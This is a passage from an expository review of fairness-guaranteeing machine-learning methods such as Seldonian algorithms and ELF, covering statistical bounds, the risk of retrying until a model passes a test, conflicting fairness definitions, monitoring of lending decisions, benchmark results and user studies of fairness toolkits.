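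Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, credit Liu and colleagues (2018) with showing that this can happen. That earlier work assumed a known formula linking decisions to later outcomes, which few banks have. Weber and colleagues' algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), uses past records instead. Each record must include the decision that the old model made and a measure of how the person fared afterwards, such as their savings rate two years on. The constraint for group B is

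g(θ) = τ − E[I | group B],

where I is the later outcome under the new model θ, and τ is the lowest acceptable average. If τ is the group's average under the old model, then g(θ) ≤ 0 means that the new model leaves the group at least as well off.

The records show what followed the old model's decisions, not the new one's. ELF corrects for this with importance sampling, which reweights the records much as Shifty does. Each record's weight is the probability that the new model would make the recorded decision, divided by the probability that the old model would.

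For example, take 100 similar applicants whom the old model approved with probability 0.5. The 50 it approved later save 12% of their income on average, and the 50 it refused save 7%. The new model would approve such applicants with probability 0.8, so each approved record gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each refused record gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimate for the new model is (50 × 1.6 × 12 + 50 × 0.4 × 7)/100 = 11%, compared with 9.5% under the old one. ELF then applies the usual safety test to the weighted outcomes.

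The method requires the old model to have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. Weber and colleagues say many models meet this condition automatically because they give every label a probability above zero. But this helps only if the old decisions were drawn at random from those probabilities. A bank that approved only applicants above a fixed cut-off has no records of what happens when people below it get loans, and reweighting the data it has cannot supply them.

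Waiting for outcomes also makes distribution shift more likely. ELF's guarantee assumes that conditions have not changed since the bank collected the data, and Weber and colleagues concede that this may be unreasonable when the data take years to gather. They tested ELF on foster-care records with artificial later outcomes, so the tests don't show how well the assumption holds in real lending.

### When the bound is approximate

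ELF can compute its upper bound with either Hoeffding's inequality or Student's t-test. With the t-test, δ is a target for the failure rate rather than a limit on it, and with few records the true rate can be far from δ.

Suppose a bank's fraud filter may wrongly block at most 0.9% of honest female applicants, and the bank accepts a 5% risk (δ = 0.05) of passing a model that violates this limit. The candidate model wrongly blocks 1%, so it should fail. If the safety data contain 100 honest women, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the model blocks none of them. The sample average is then zero and the values don't vary, so the t-test adds no margin and the model passes. The risk of passing this model is still about 12% with 500 women, and it is below 2% with 5,000.

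Hoeffding's inequality avoids the problem but needs at least 18,493 women, even if the model blocks none of them. For yes-or-no outcomes, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound needs only 332 women if the model blocks none, and it still keeps the risk at 5% or less.

This exact bound doesn't work for quantities such as savings or financial losses. Hoeffding's inequality does, provided the practitioner knows the highest and lowest possible values. Importance weights can make that range very wide. Giguere and colleagues advise using a non-approximate bound when there are very few records, though such bounds are also hardest to pass then.

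### Retrying until something passes

A practitioner who gets "No Solution Found" will usually change something and try again. The Seldonian Toolkit's loan tutorial suggests trying more training iterations or different learning rates, but δ limits the risk of only a single run.

As in the earlier example of 100 unfair models, the chances of a lucky pass build up. With 20 unfair models, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

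1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

The tests are independent only if each one uses fresh safety data. If the practitioner reuses the same records, the risk can be lower or higher than 64%. It stays near 5% if the models are almost identical, because they pass or fail together. If each model passes on a different set of unlucky samples, the risks add up to 100% (20 × 0.05 = 1).

Repeated attempts are most dangerous with the t-test. With Hoeffding's inequality, an unfair model in the approval example had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing, so 20 attempts would raise the chance to only about 1 in 5,000.

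The usual correction divides δ by the number of attempts. At δ = 0.0025 per test, the risks of 20 tests add up to at most 0.05, even if every test uses the same records. The model in the approval example would then need 1,476 people per group to pass, instead of 877.

This correction is enough only if the 20 candidates are fixed before anyone uses the safety data. A practitioner who learns only that each model failed, and stops at the first pass, meets that condition. They can reach the twentieth attempt only by failing the first 19, so the safety data has no influence on which 20 models they would try.

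Now suppose the practitioner keeps tuning after a pass to improve accuracy, and lets each pass or fail decide the next settings. There are two possible second models, four possible third models and 1,048,575 possible models over 20 attempts. The practitioner trains only 20 of them, but the safety data helped choose which 20. To be safe, δ has to be divided by 1,048,575, and the model then needs 3,649 people per group. More detailed feedback creates many more possible models. The toolkit can show the model's loss on the safety data and the upper bounds on the constraints, and the simple correction no longer holds if the practitioner tunes a model in response to either.

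*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that reusing held-out data in this way easily leads to overfitting, where results fit the held-out records but not new ones. One of its remedies, based on description length, works on the same principle as the count above. Another is a "reusable holdout". *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains that this mechanism compares a result on the exploration data with the corresponding result on the held-out data. If they are similar, it releases only the exploration result, so it reveals very little about the held-out records. The mechanism can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses, and this limit grows with the square of the number of held-out records.

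Studies of mitigation methods show that a favourable result can be misleading. Black and colleagues trained models with Fairlearn on ten random splits of the Boston mortgage data. Logistic regression was the least fair of the four model types on average, with a gap of 20.1% compared with 9.0% to 10.6% for the others. On one split, however, its gap was 6.7% and it looked like the fairest. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that when models for medical images and face recognition were trained to be fair on a held-out set, their fairness on separate test data got worse in every case.

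The simplest protection is to tune only on the candidate data and use the safety data once. If the model fails, the practitioner needs new records to test again. Black and colleagues also recommend registering the planned fairness tests in advance and documenting every analysis, which would let an outsider see how many attempts came before a pass.

Practitioners can also switch the constraint instead of the model. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) treats trying attributes until one gives a favourable score as a form of the same multiple-comparisons problem, which has standard corrections. It treats switching between fairness metrics as a separate misuse. Dividing δ wouldn't fix this second problem, because a model can truly satisfy equal opportunity and still have very different approval rates across groups.

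### Constraints that cannot all hold

Some combinations of constraints are impossible to satisfy with a useful model. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 40 of 100 in group B. A model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and approved | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Would not repay, but approved | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
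| All approved | 56% | 44% |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 86% | 73% |

The model satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. To see that no adjustment can fix this, let t be the approval rate for people who would repay and f the rate for people who wouldn't, each the same in both groups. The overall approval rates are 0.6t + 0.4f in group A and 0.4t + 0.6f in group B, so the gap is

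(0.6t + 0.4f) − (0.4t + 0.6f) = 0.2(t − f).

It is zero only if t = f. The model is then useless to the bank, because it approves people who would default as readily as people who would repay.

The last row of the table shows another conflict, because an approved applicant from group A is more likely to repay than one from group B. A similar conflict lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. ProPublica showed that the software's error rates differed by race, and the developer replied that its scores were equally accurate for each group. In 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved more generally that when groups differ in their true rates of the predicted outcome, no imperfect predictor can satisfy certain natural definitions of fairness at the same time.

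Tolerances loosen the conflict but don't remove it. Suppose the groups may differ by up to 5 points in overall approval, in approval of people who would repay, and in approval of people who wouldn't. The most accurate model that meets these limits classifies about 74.5% of applicants correctly, compared with about 80% for the model in the table. A bank can add an accuracy requirement as another constraint, as Weber and colleagues did. If this bank requires 80%, it should expect "No Solution Found" however much data it collects. If it sets no accuracy requirement, the algorithm could return a model that approves everyone, which satisfies all three fairness constraints perfectly.

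Hoag and colleagues list contradictory requirements as one cause of "No Solution Found", but the output looks the same when the bank has too little data. The toolkit's tutorial suggests investigating with the toolkit's testing library, which reruns the algorithm on increasing amounts of data. If the share of runs that return a model rises, more data will probably help. If it stays at zero, the constraints may conflict, or the largest dataset may still be far too small. For standard definitions, it is quicker to check algebraically for conflicts before running these tests.

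A refusal still alerts the practitioner to a problem, but it doesn't show the bank which constraint to give up. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that the choice depends on the setting and that mathematics can't settle it. In a first screening of job applications, wrongly letting someone through makes only a little extra work for the employer, while wrongly rejecting someone ends their chances. In criminal justice, they suggest, the more worrying mistake may be wrongly labelling someone dangerous, because that can keep the person locked up.

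### Whether the constraint describes fairness

Selbst and colleagues also argue more broadly that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and that a model is only one part of such a system. Treating fairness as a property of the model therefore leaves out much of what makes an outcome fair or unfair.

Part of this objection is that a guarantee about a model may not extend to the decisions people make with it. Selbst and colleagues use the example of a tool that gives judges risk scores and is guaranteed to keep racial disparity within some percentage. Judges follow such scores inconsistently, so the guarantee may not hold for their decisions. Or suppose a bank's model approves 50% of men and 45% of women, where the gap is limited to 15 points. If loan officers accept every approval of a man but overturn a quarter of the approvals of women,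 the final rates are 50% and about 34%. The gap is then about 16 points, which exceeds the limit even though the model still meets it.

A formula also leaves out how someone reached a decision, and fairness often depends on that. Firing a person because of their race is illegal in the United States, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is identical. The 0.8 in the Seldonian Toolkit's ready-made "disparate impact" constraint reflects an American guideline on selection rates. Selbst and colleagues point out that this threshold is only the first step of a legal test. The later steps, which no constraint on approval rates captures, concern whether the employer had a business need and whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

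They add that people disagree about what is fair and change their minds over time, so writing one definition into code means taking a side. Labelling code "fair" also encourages people to reuse it in settings it wasn't designed for. And a team that starts from a model may never ask whether the bank should use one. "No Solution Found" means only that one candidate failed one test, so it doesn't answer that question either.

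In reply, a defender of guaranteeing components can say that loan officers also take sides, and nobody can read the standard they apply. A constraint string specifies which groups the bank compares, the measure it uses, and the gap it accepts. Applicants or a regulator could object that a gap of 0.15 is too large, or that the bank should compare defaults instead of approvals. Weber and colleagues note that an adversary could use ELF to enforce bias, and a published constraint would make such misuse easier to spot. Hoag and colleagues' toolkit fits this reply because domain experts can write the constraint themselves.

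The two positions are closer than they look. Selbst and colleagues say developers can avoid the problem without rejecting mathematical definitions. They want developers to consider whose problem a definition solves and who took part in choosing it. Both questions are easier to discuss when the definition is written down.

But the reply works only if the bank shows the constraint to outsiders, ideally along with any others it tried and dropped. The constraint also has no effect on loan officers who override the model. Selbst and colleagues worry that people will consider the problem solved once a system contains a mathematical definition of fairness. In that case, a written constraint could end debate about fairness instead of prompting it as intended.

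### Monitoring decisions in use

Some of these failures show up only after the bank starts using the model, which is a reason to keep measuring. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) describes monitors that update an estimate of a system's unfairness after each decision, with a margin of error at a chosen confidence level. A monitor doesn't need all the bank's data. In the paper's lending example, it uses each applicant's group and whether they got the loan, but not their credit score, so an outside body could run it.

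If such a monitor records final decisions instead of the model's recommendations, it can also detect the effect of loan officers' overrides. However, Henzinger and colleagues' method requires the process behind the decisions to stay the same over time and to have run long enough to settle into a stable pattern. Some of their earlier work relaxes the first requirement, which matters for detecting distribution shift.

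Monitoring can also be slow. Suppose a bank decides applications from 100 men and 100 women a month, and the observed gap is 0.25 against a limit of 0.15. The Hoeffding calculation from the approval example would need about nine months of data to establish with 95% confidence that the true gap is over the limit. An approximate test would need a little over one month. Checking after every decision makes either method take somewhat longer, because repeated checks require a wider margin. The bank has already turned people down by the time the monitor detects the problem, so monitoring can limit the harm from a failed guarantee but can't replace the test before release.

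## Benchmark tests: whether the guarantees hold and what they cost

The proof behind a Seldonian algorithm doesn't cover how often the algorithm returns a model, how accurate that model is, or whether the code has bugs. So researchers have run these algorithms hundreds of times on data where they could check the results, usually against a large set of records that the algorithm never saw.

### Predicting student grades

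The main fairness test by Thomas and colleagues used the 43,303 student records described earlier, which come from Brazil. Each model had to predict, from nine entrance exam scores, whether a student's average grade over the first three semesters would be at least 3.0. The researchers tested five fairness constraints separately, each with δ = 0.05:

| Constraint | What it compares between men and women | Limit |
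|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of positive rates | At least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Difference in positive rates | At most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in false negative rates | At most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in false positive rates | At most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Differences in both error rates | At most 0.35 |

They ran 250 trials for each amount of training data. In each trial they drew a random training set, ran every method on it, and tested the resulting models on a larger set of the remaining students. The comparison methods were standard classifiers, which ignore fairness, and two methods designed to reduce unfairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints.

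Both Seldonian versions, the strict one and the one with the t-test, returned unfair models in fewer than 5% of trials for every constraint. The standard classifiers typically returned unfair models regardless of how much data they had. The two mitigating methods returned fair models in only some settings. With small training sets, they often returned unfair models even under the fairness definitions they were designed for.

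Some of the other comparisons were lopsided. The Fairlearn code of the time could enforce only demographic parity and equalized odds, so Thomas and colleagues had it enforce equalized odds in place of the other three constraints. For those three, they also tried a tolerance of 1.0, which permits any gap because two rates can't differ by more than 1. Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact. Thomas and colleagues disclose all this, but the rivals' failures on small training sets, under the definitions they were designed to enforce, are stronger evidence than these comparisons.

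The trials also left out an obvious alternative, which is to use Fairlearn, measure the gap on held-out records, and discard a model that looks unfair. Instead, they treated every model Fairlearn produced as final. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a final check than for the Seldonian way of training.

Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that, with the guarantee, accuracy and the share of trials that returned a model were low in some cases. With enough data, however, their algorithms consistently returned fair models that were about as accurate as the best alternatives, which were often unfair.

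In their other test on these records, models predicted the grade itself. One competing method added a penalty for unfairness to the training objective, and the practitioner had to choose how heavily to weight it. The average errors for men and women differed by 0.28 grade points with ordinary regression, 0.26 with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 0.04 with a weight of 1.0. The Seldonian versions reduced the difference to between 0.01 and 0.03, but their squared errors were slightly larger than those of the standard methods. The penalty with a weight of 1.0 was therefore almost as fair, but Thomas and colleagues calculate that it still had more than a 5% chance of exceeding the limit of 0.05, and the practitioner would have had to guess the right weight.

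In this second test, all 43,303 runs of each Seldonian version returned a model. This is weaker evidence than 43,303 independent runs would be, because each run left out only one student, so any two runs trained on almost identical data.

### The same test with a newer Fairlearn

Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* describes how the toolkit's developers later repeated the five-constraint test with Fairlearn 0.7.0, which supports more fairness definitions than the original test's version 0.2.0. The old Fairlearn models never reached the best accuracy in the experiment, but the new ones came close to it with almost any amount of data.

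Fairlearn still violated the constraints, and for disparate impact it did so with high probability at most sample sizes. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm always satisfied the constraints, but it needed more data than any other method to return a model and to reach its best accuracy. The newer Fairlearn therefore made the choice harder for a practitioner with few records, because it returned an accurate model with no assurance that it met the constraints, while the toolkit might not return one.

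The re-run is weaker evidence than the original in some respects. It left out the strict algorithm, because the toolkit supports only quasi-Seldonian ones, and it used 50 trials for each amount of data instead of 250. An algorithm with a 5% failure rate would have no failures in 50 trials about 8% of the time, so the absence of failures at one sample size proves little. Their absence across many sample sizes and five constraints is more convincing.

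Both versions of the experiment also drew the training and test records from the same pool of students, so neither tests the effect of distribution shift.

### How much data a guarantee takes

Thomas and colleagues used artificial records of job applicants to measure how much extra data the strict guarantee requires. The task was to predict an applicant's aptitude from a single score for résumé quality, without overrating one group relative to the other. With δ = 0.05, the t-test version needed about 10,000 records to return a model in more than half of trials, and the strict version needed about 300,000. The strict version never returned an unfair model in 200 trials at each size, but few employers have records of 300,000 past applicants.

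The toolkit's demonstration needed much less data. Hoag and colleagues created an artificial dataset of house sizes, prices and two zip codes, then required a model to predict prices about equally well in both zip codes. The Seldonian algorithm returned no models until it had roughly 1,000 records. Ordinary linear regression always returned a model, but it violated the constraint every time. The Seldonian models never violated it, but their predictions were less accurate. Hoag and colleagues chose the example to make the trade-offs visible, so neither the 1,000 records nor the loss of accuracy predicts results on other data.

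The toolkit's testing library summarises such an experiment in three plots, each with the amount of data along the bottom:

- **Accuracy** (or error) of the models that each method returned.
- **Solution rate**, the share of runs that returned a model.
- **Failure rate**, the share of runs that returned a model which violates the constraint.

A practitioner needs all three measures before choosing a method. Suppose a bank has 2,000 records, and at that size the plots show an accuracy of 80%, a solution rate of 40% and a failure rate of 2%. The bank will probably get no model. If it gets one, the chance that the model is unfair is 2/40, or 5%, because the 2% is a share of all runs. The 80% covers only the runs that returned a model, so the accuracy plot for house prices is blank below 1,000 records, where no run returned one.

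Producing trustworthy plots also requires data. In the student experiment, each trial used more records for testing models than for training them. A bank with 1,000 records that did the same could train on fewer than 500 of them, so it would learn little about how the algorithm behaves with all 1,000. A bank with so few records also has the most reason to worry about getting "No Solution Found".

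How much a user loses from a refusal depends on what they already have. Thomas and colleagues also tested a Seldonian algorithm that adjusts insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The constraint, which concerned safety instead of fairness, was that a new dosing rule must not make low blood sugar more common. The algorithm kept the existing rule until it had enough evidence to change it. It found safe improvements with one to five months of data, a wait that does little harm to a patient whose existing treatment is tolerable. It never broke the constraint in 200 trials, whereas a standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

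### Guarantees about later outcomes

Weber and colleagues tested ELF, the algorithm that limits harm appearing after a decision, on a harder task, predicting whether young people leaving foster care would have a full-time job. The new model had to leave both Black and White youth at least as well off later as the old model did, with δ = 0.1 for each group.

In 500 trials, ELF never returned an unfair model. It returned no model when given fewer than 1,000 records, and returned one 91% of the time when given 4,096. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other methods, and the difference shrank as the data grew. Every other method failed the constraint for Black youth in every trial. This doesn't mean that those methods malfunctioned, because Weber and colleagues had set them to enforce ordinary definitions of fairness, such as demographic parity, or none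 at all.

Weber and colleagues generated the later outcomes with a formula that made the task simpler than it sounds:

outcome = α × prediction + (1 − α) × noise,

where the prediction is 1 or 0 and the noise has a different average for each race. Only the first term depends on the model. Leaving a group no worse off therefore just means giving it positive predictions at least as often as the old model did. In real life, a prediction might help one person and harm another.

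In the main test, α was 0.9, so the prediction largely determined the outcome. As Weber and colleagues lowered α towards zero, ELF returned no model more often and its accuracy fell from 90% to 84%, but it still never returned an unfair model. A bank's conditions are probably closer to the low end, since many things besides a loan decision affect someone's savings two years later.

### Tests by other groups

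Few outside groups have tested components that guarantee fairness. The student-grade, house-price and foster-care results all come from the method's inventors and their collaborators. Hoag and colleagues mention six groups of graduate students trying the toolkit on other problems, but these groups were at the same university, and the paper reports no results from them. The two published reproductions, both from 2023, are of Shifty, the algorithm for populations whose make-up changes.

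Buchner and colleagues reran the original experiments, which took 80 hours of computing. They confirmed the fairness guarantee but not the claim that Shifty loses no accuracy. The accuracy comparison was flawed because, as they explain in their slides, Shifty and its rivals used different types of classifier and different training methods, and either could cause a difference in accuracy.

Buchner and colleagues also relied on the original authors' code, with small adjustments. The code had little documentation, some of its settings differed from those in the paper, and they found it hard to verify that each part worked as expected. A mistake in it could have affected both sets of results.

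Agafonov and colleagues added a new dataset and another type of classifier. According to the notes published with their code, Shifty never returned an unfair model and was about 3% less accurate than other fairness algorithms. They counted this as support for the claim that the loss of accuracy is "minor". Buchner and colleagues were checking a claim of no loss, so the two findings are compatible.

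Agafonov and colleagues did not find enough evidence that Shifty stops returning "No Solution Found" when it has more training data. This matters more to a practitioner than the 3%, because collecting more records is the natural response to that result and can be slow and expensive.

### How reliable the alternatives are

A bank that finds these drawbacks too great can instead use common fairness practices that come without a guarantee, such as deleting the column for sex or setting a separate cut-off score for each group. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight such practices still have the same effect when the data change slightly. They used six prediction tasks, including income, reoffending and exam success.

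Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which others. Researchers often can't tell from the data which way an arrow should point. In American census records, for example, gender might influence occupation, or occupation might influence gender. Monjezi and colleagues generated artificial datasets from different versions of the graph, kept only records that resembled the real ones, and trained models on each dataset. They then used a computer search to look for pairs of datasets on which the same practice had opposite effects.

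Deleting the gender column from the census data, for example, reduced the equal-opportunity gap by 0.13 on one dataset and increased it by 0.09 on the other. The models' overall performance hardly differed, so a practitioner who watched only accuracy would not have noticed either change.

The two methods that adjust a finished model's outputs, one of which uses separate cut-offs, were unreliable in most cases. Certain settings for logistic regression and one technique for choosing which columns to keep had steadier effects, but on the census data that technique consistently made models less fair.

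Because the search is designed to find contradictions, these results don't measure how often a practice fails on ordinary data. Other work suggests failures are common. *FairSelect* (2026) tested mitigation methods on artificial and clinical data, and only a minority of single-method runs improved fairness scores. Many had no benefit or made disparities worse.

None of the eight practices that Monjezi and colleagues tested was a component that guarantees fairness, so their results can't show which kind of library is more reliable. They do give less reason to trust a practice because it worked elsewhere. A safety test avoids that problem because it checks the particular model on the bank's own records, but it doesn't protect against distribution shift.

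Bad records can undermine both kinds of component. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) corrupted training data and found that wrong labels on up to 10% of it significantly reduced both accuracy and fairness. Its fairness tests covered mitigating methods, but wrong labels can also make a safety test give the wrong result.

Suppose a model approves 80% of the people in group A who would repay. In group B, 400 of 1,000 applicants would repay, and the model approves 240 of them, or 60%. If the bank's records wrongly list 100 of the 160 refused repayers as people who would default, group B appears to have only 300 repayers, and the model appears to approve 80% of them. The measured 20-point gap disappears, although only one in ten of group B's labels is wrong. Collecting more records with the same errors would only make the safety test more likely to pass the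 model as fair.

### Choices outside the experiments

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the constraints beforehand and a program ran the trials. Practitioners have to choose the constraints themselves, and even experts can report one inconsistently. Thomas and colleagues give their limit for demographic parity as 0.15, but Seldonian ML attributes a limit of 0.2 to them and uses that in the re-run. A model with a gap of 0.18 would violate the 0.15 limit but satisfy the 0.2 limit.

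The practitioner also has to interpret the results. Thomas and colleagues warn of a "common misconception" about their chart of average errors for men and women. Readers take it to mean that the Seldonian algorithms predicted every student's grade more accurately, but the predictions were slightly worse overall. The average error can be near zero even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

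When a trial ended in "No Solution Found", the program recorded the result and started the next one. A practitioner with a deadline might collect more data, loosen the limit, retry until something passes, or switch to a library that always returns a model. The benchmarks contain no data on how practitioners choose among these options, and one who chooses badly could still end up using an unfair model, even if the guarantee held in every trial.

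## Controlled experiments with people: better models, and the risk of over-trust

No experiment seems to have compared practitioners who use a component that guarantees fairness with practitioners who don't. The *Curriculum Vitae* of Yuriy Brun (2026), who co-wrote the main Seldonian papers, lists no such experiment. The evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers have tested whether other fairness tools lead people to build fairer models and, in separate studies, what leads people to trust an unfair model.

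### Fifty-four students and three toolkits

Johnson, Bartola and colleagues (2020), in *Fairkit, Fairkit, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, compared toolkits by having the same people use each of them. Their own toolkit, fairkit-learn, trains many models with different algorithms and settings, and scores each one for accuracy and fairness. It then plots only the models for which any gain in fairness would reduce accuracy. Using records of American defendants, it trained about 80 models and plotted seven. The plot showed that lowering accuracy from 68% to 63% would raise the ratio of the groups' positive rates from 45% to 69%. Fairkit-learn includes AI Fairness 360's mitigation algorithms, but it has no safety test and guarantees nothing about new data.

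The participants were 54 students on an advanced software engineering course, only one of whom had worked as a data scientist. As homework, each student worked with three datasets, on reoffending, German credit and American incomes, using a different toolkit for each. The other two toolkits were AI Fairness 360 and scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library with no fairness functions. Johnson and colleagues randomized the order. With each toolkit, students had to pick the most accurate model, the fairest model and the model that best balanced the two.

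These are the averages across the datasets for the fairest and the balanced models. A smaller gap or a ratio closer to 1 means a fairer model.

| Students looked for | Toolkit | Gap in positive rates | Equal-opportunity gap | Ratio of positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest model | scikit-learn | 0.213 | 0.154 | 0.570 | 73.4% |
| Fairest model | AI Fairness 360 | 0.200 | 0.061 | 0.814 | 81.6% |
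| Fairest model | fairkit-learn | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.725 | 78.8% |
| Best balance | scikit-learn | 0.242 | 0.171 | 0.533 | 74.7% |
| Best balance | AI Fairness 360 | 0.258 | 0.076 | 0.820 | 82.2% |
| Best balance | fairkit-learn | 0.229 | 0.070 | 0.829 | 81.5% |

When students aimed only for fairness, the models they chose with AI Fairness 360 were both the fairest and the most accurate. When they aimed to balance fairness and accuracy, their fairkit-learn models were slightly fairer and their AI Fairness 360 models slightly more accurate. Models chosen with either toolkit were better than those chosen with scikit-learn on accuracy and most measures of fairness.

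Johnson and colleagues say that people using fairkit-learn can select models up to 67% fairer and 10% more accurate than those they are likely to train with scikit-learn. The 10% matches a comparison with scikit-learn's default models, which averaged 74.1% accuracy, not the models that students chose. None of the averages shows a 67% improvement in fairness, so that figure probably comes from a single dataset.

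Oddly, students who used fairkit-learn chose less fair models when fairness was their only goal. Their "fairest" models had a larger equal-opportunity gap, a worse ratio of positive rates, and lower accuracy than their balanced ones. Perhaps they picked one of the many fairness measures available and did badly on the rest. The gap in positive rates barely differed between toolkits. It averaged at least 0.20 in every row, so a typical model from this experiment should fail the 0.15 limit in the earlier approval example.

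When the students explained how they had looked for a fair model with scikit-learn, 25 said they used some metric, and 21 of those used accuracy or something close to it. Eight chose a model because it had the highest accuracy. Three did the opposite because they believed that a fair model must sacrifice accuracy. Another 15 described their choice as an educated guess. Anyone who confuses fairness with accuracy will struggle to write a sensible fairness constraint.

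The experiment relied on student homework, a common weakness in such studies, and the researchers were testing their own product. A practitioner who searches through dozens of models may also choose one that looks fair only by chance, as with the 100 unfair models, unless they check the selected model on new records.

Johnson and colleagues also criticise algorithms that guarantee fairness, because these can fail to return a model even when a fair one exists and don't help data scientists understand how much the constraint reduces model quality. Two of the paper's authors, Brun and Stephen Giguere, had worked on Seldonian algorithms. The Seldonian Toolkit's testing library, which came later, partly addresses the second criticism by plotting accuracy, but nobody has tested whether practitioners understand the plots.

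### Warnings during the work

Fairkit-learn is useful only to someone who already wants to compare models for fairness. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) tested a measuring component that runs automatically. Retrograde is an extension for JupyterLab, an editor in which data scientists write and run code in small blocks. It tracks the data through each step of the code and displays notifications about possible problems. Some notifications point out columns that record race or gender, or that correlate with them. Others report missing data or show how the model's errors differ between groups.

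Harrison and colleagues paid 51 data scientists $80 each to spend about two hours building a model that would approve or refuse loans without human oversight. Most had professional experience in data science or machine learning. The researchers invented the loan records so they could plant problems in them. In the records, lenders had approved 13% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, and many women with approved loans had no income listed. The instructions didn't mention fairness. Seventeen participants saw notifications throughout the task, 17 saw them only near the end, and 17 never saw any.

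| | No notifications | Only near the end | Throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender in the final model | 12 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Used ZIP code in the final model | 9 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 8 of 17 |
| Deleted all rows with missing data | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Average F1 score | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Average racial gap in F1 score | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Uncomfortable deploying the model | 47% | 76% | 65% |

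The F1 score combines how often the model's approvals are correct with how often it approves people it should approve. The racial gap is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among racial groups.

Early warnings seem to have changed which columns people used. Participants who got the same information near the end mostly left race and gender in, and one explained that the notifications "only popped up at the end". Timing made less difference to the racial gap in F1 scores, which had a median of 0.22 in both groups that saw notifications and 0.31 in the group that didn't. Some gaps didn't shrink, including the racial gap in false positive rates, which averaged 0.15 or 0.16 in all three conditions.

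Harrison and colleagues considered 17 people per group too few for statistical comparisons. If notifications had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 against 5 would occur about 4% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), and this is the most striking of many comparisons. The participants' comments make the effect more believable, since several named the notifications as their reason for leaving out race and gender.

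Leaving those columns out is also a poor measure of fairness, because it can widen the gap between groups, as in the two-district example. If a practitioner also deletes them from the data, nobody can run a safety test that compares the groups.

None of the 34 participants without early notifications calculated the model's errors separately for each group, although they had the skills to do so and the data contained a very large racial difference in approvals. This is a problem for any library that requires practitioners to write a constraint, because those who don't think to measure a gap probably won't think to limit it.

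The notifications also had a drawback. Fourteen of the 17 people who saw them throughout felt limited or stymied during the task, compared with eight of those who saw none. One participant complained of being "given the info but not really told how to make decisions". A component that guarantees fairness would spare practitioners some of this difficulty, but someone who gets "No Solution Found" has even less information to act on than Retrograde's users had.

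*Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows* (Li and Toxtli-Hernández, 2026) tested simpler warnings on people with no expertise in machine learning. Participants had ten minutes to train a model to predict mortgage approvals, and were asked to get the best possible performance. They used a web tool, where they ticked the columns to include and chose one of three algorithms. Half the participants saw only performance scores. The other half saw a caution about bias if they ticked race, gender or ethnicity, and a chart after training that showed how often the model approved the right people in each group.

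The people who saw the warnings used an average of 1.12 of the three protected attributes, compared with 2.35 for the others. The largest equal-opportunity gap in their models averaged 4.7 percentage points, compared with 14.2 in the others' models. Both differences would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the caution and the chart, because the same people saw both. Li and Toxtli-Hernández excluded 14 of the 48 participants for failing attention checks or ignoring instructions. Their outcome measures also leave out the accuracy of the final models, so a bank couldn't tell how narrowing the gap affected accuracy.

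They conclude that the warnings didn't harm usability, which averaged 68.0 out of 100 with warnings and 72.1 without. But with only 34 people, the result is compatible with a true loss of up to about 12 points. Still, the fairness prompt seems to have worked in a hard setting, a ten-minute task with instructions to maximise performance.

### What leads people to trust an unfair model

Both sets of warnings tended to make people less confident in their models. In Harrison and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of participants without notifications thought their model was the best the data allowed, compared with fewer than a quarter of those with notifications. Li and Toxtli-Hernández asked how morally acceptable the submitted model would be for real loan decisions. The average rating was 3.05 out of 7 with warnings and 3.60 without, although a difference of that size could be chance. In both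 experiments, the people with more doubts had, on average, built fairer models.

People may react differently, though, to good news such as a passed safety test. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) measured how true but irrelevant details affect people's support for an unfair model. Their model predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everybody will pass.

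Eighty-three people recruited online each judged eight candidates after being shown the model's predictions. One group saw each candidate's profile and a short note on the model's origins, which mentioned a prestigious university. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates from the training data. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

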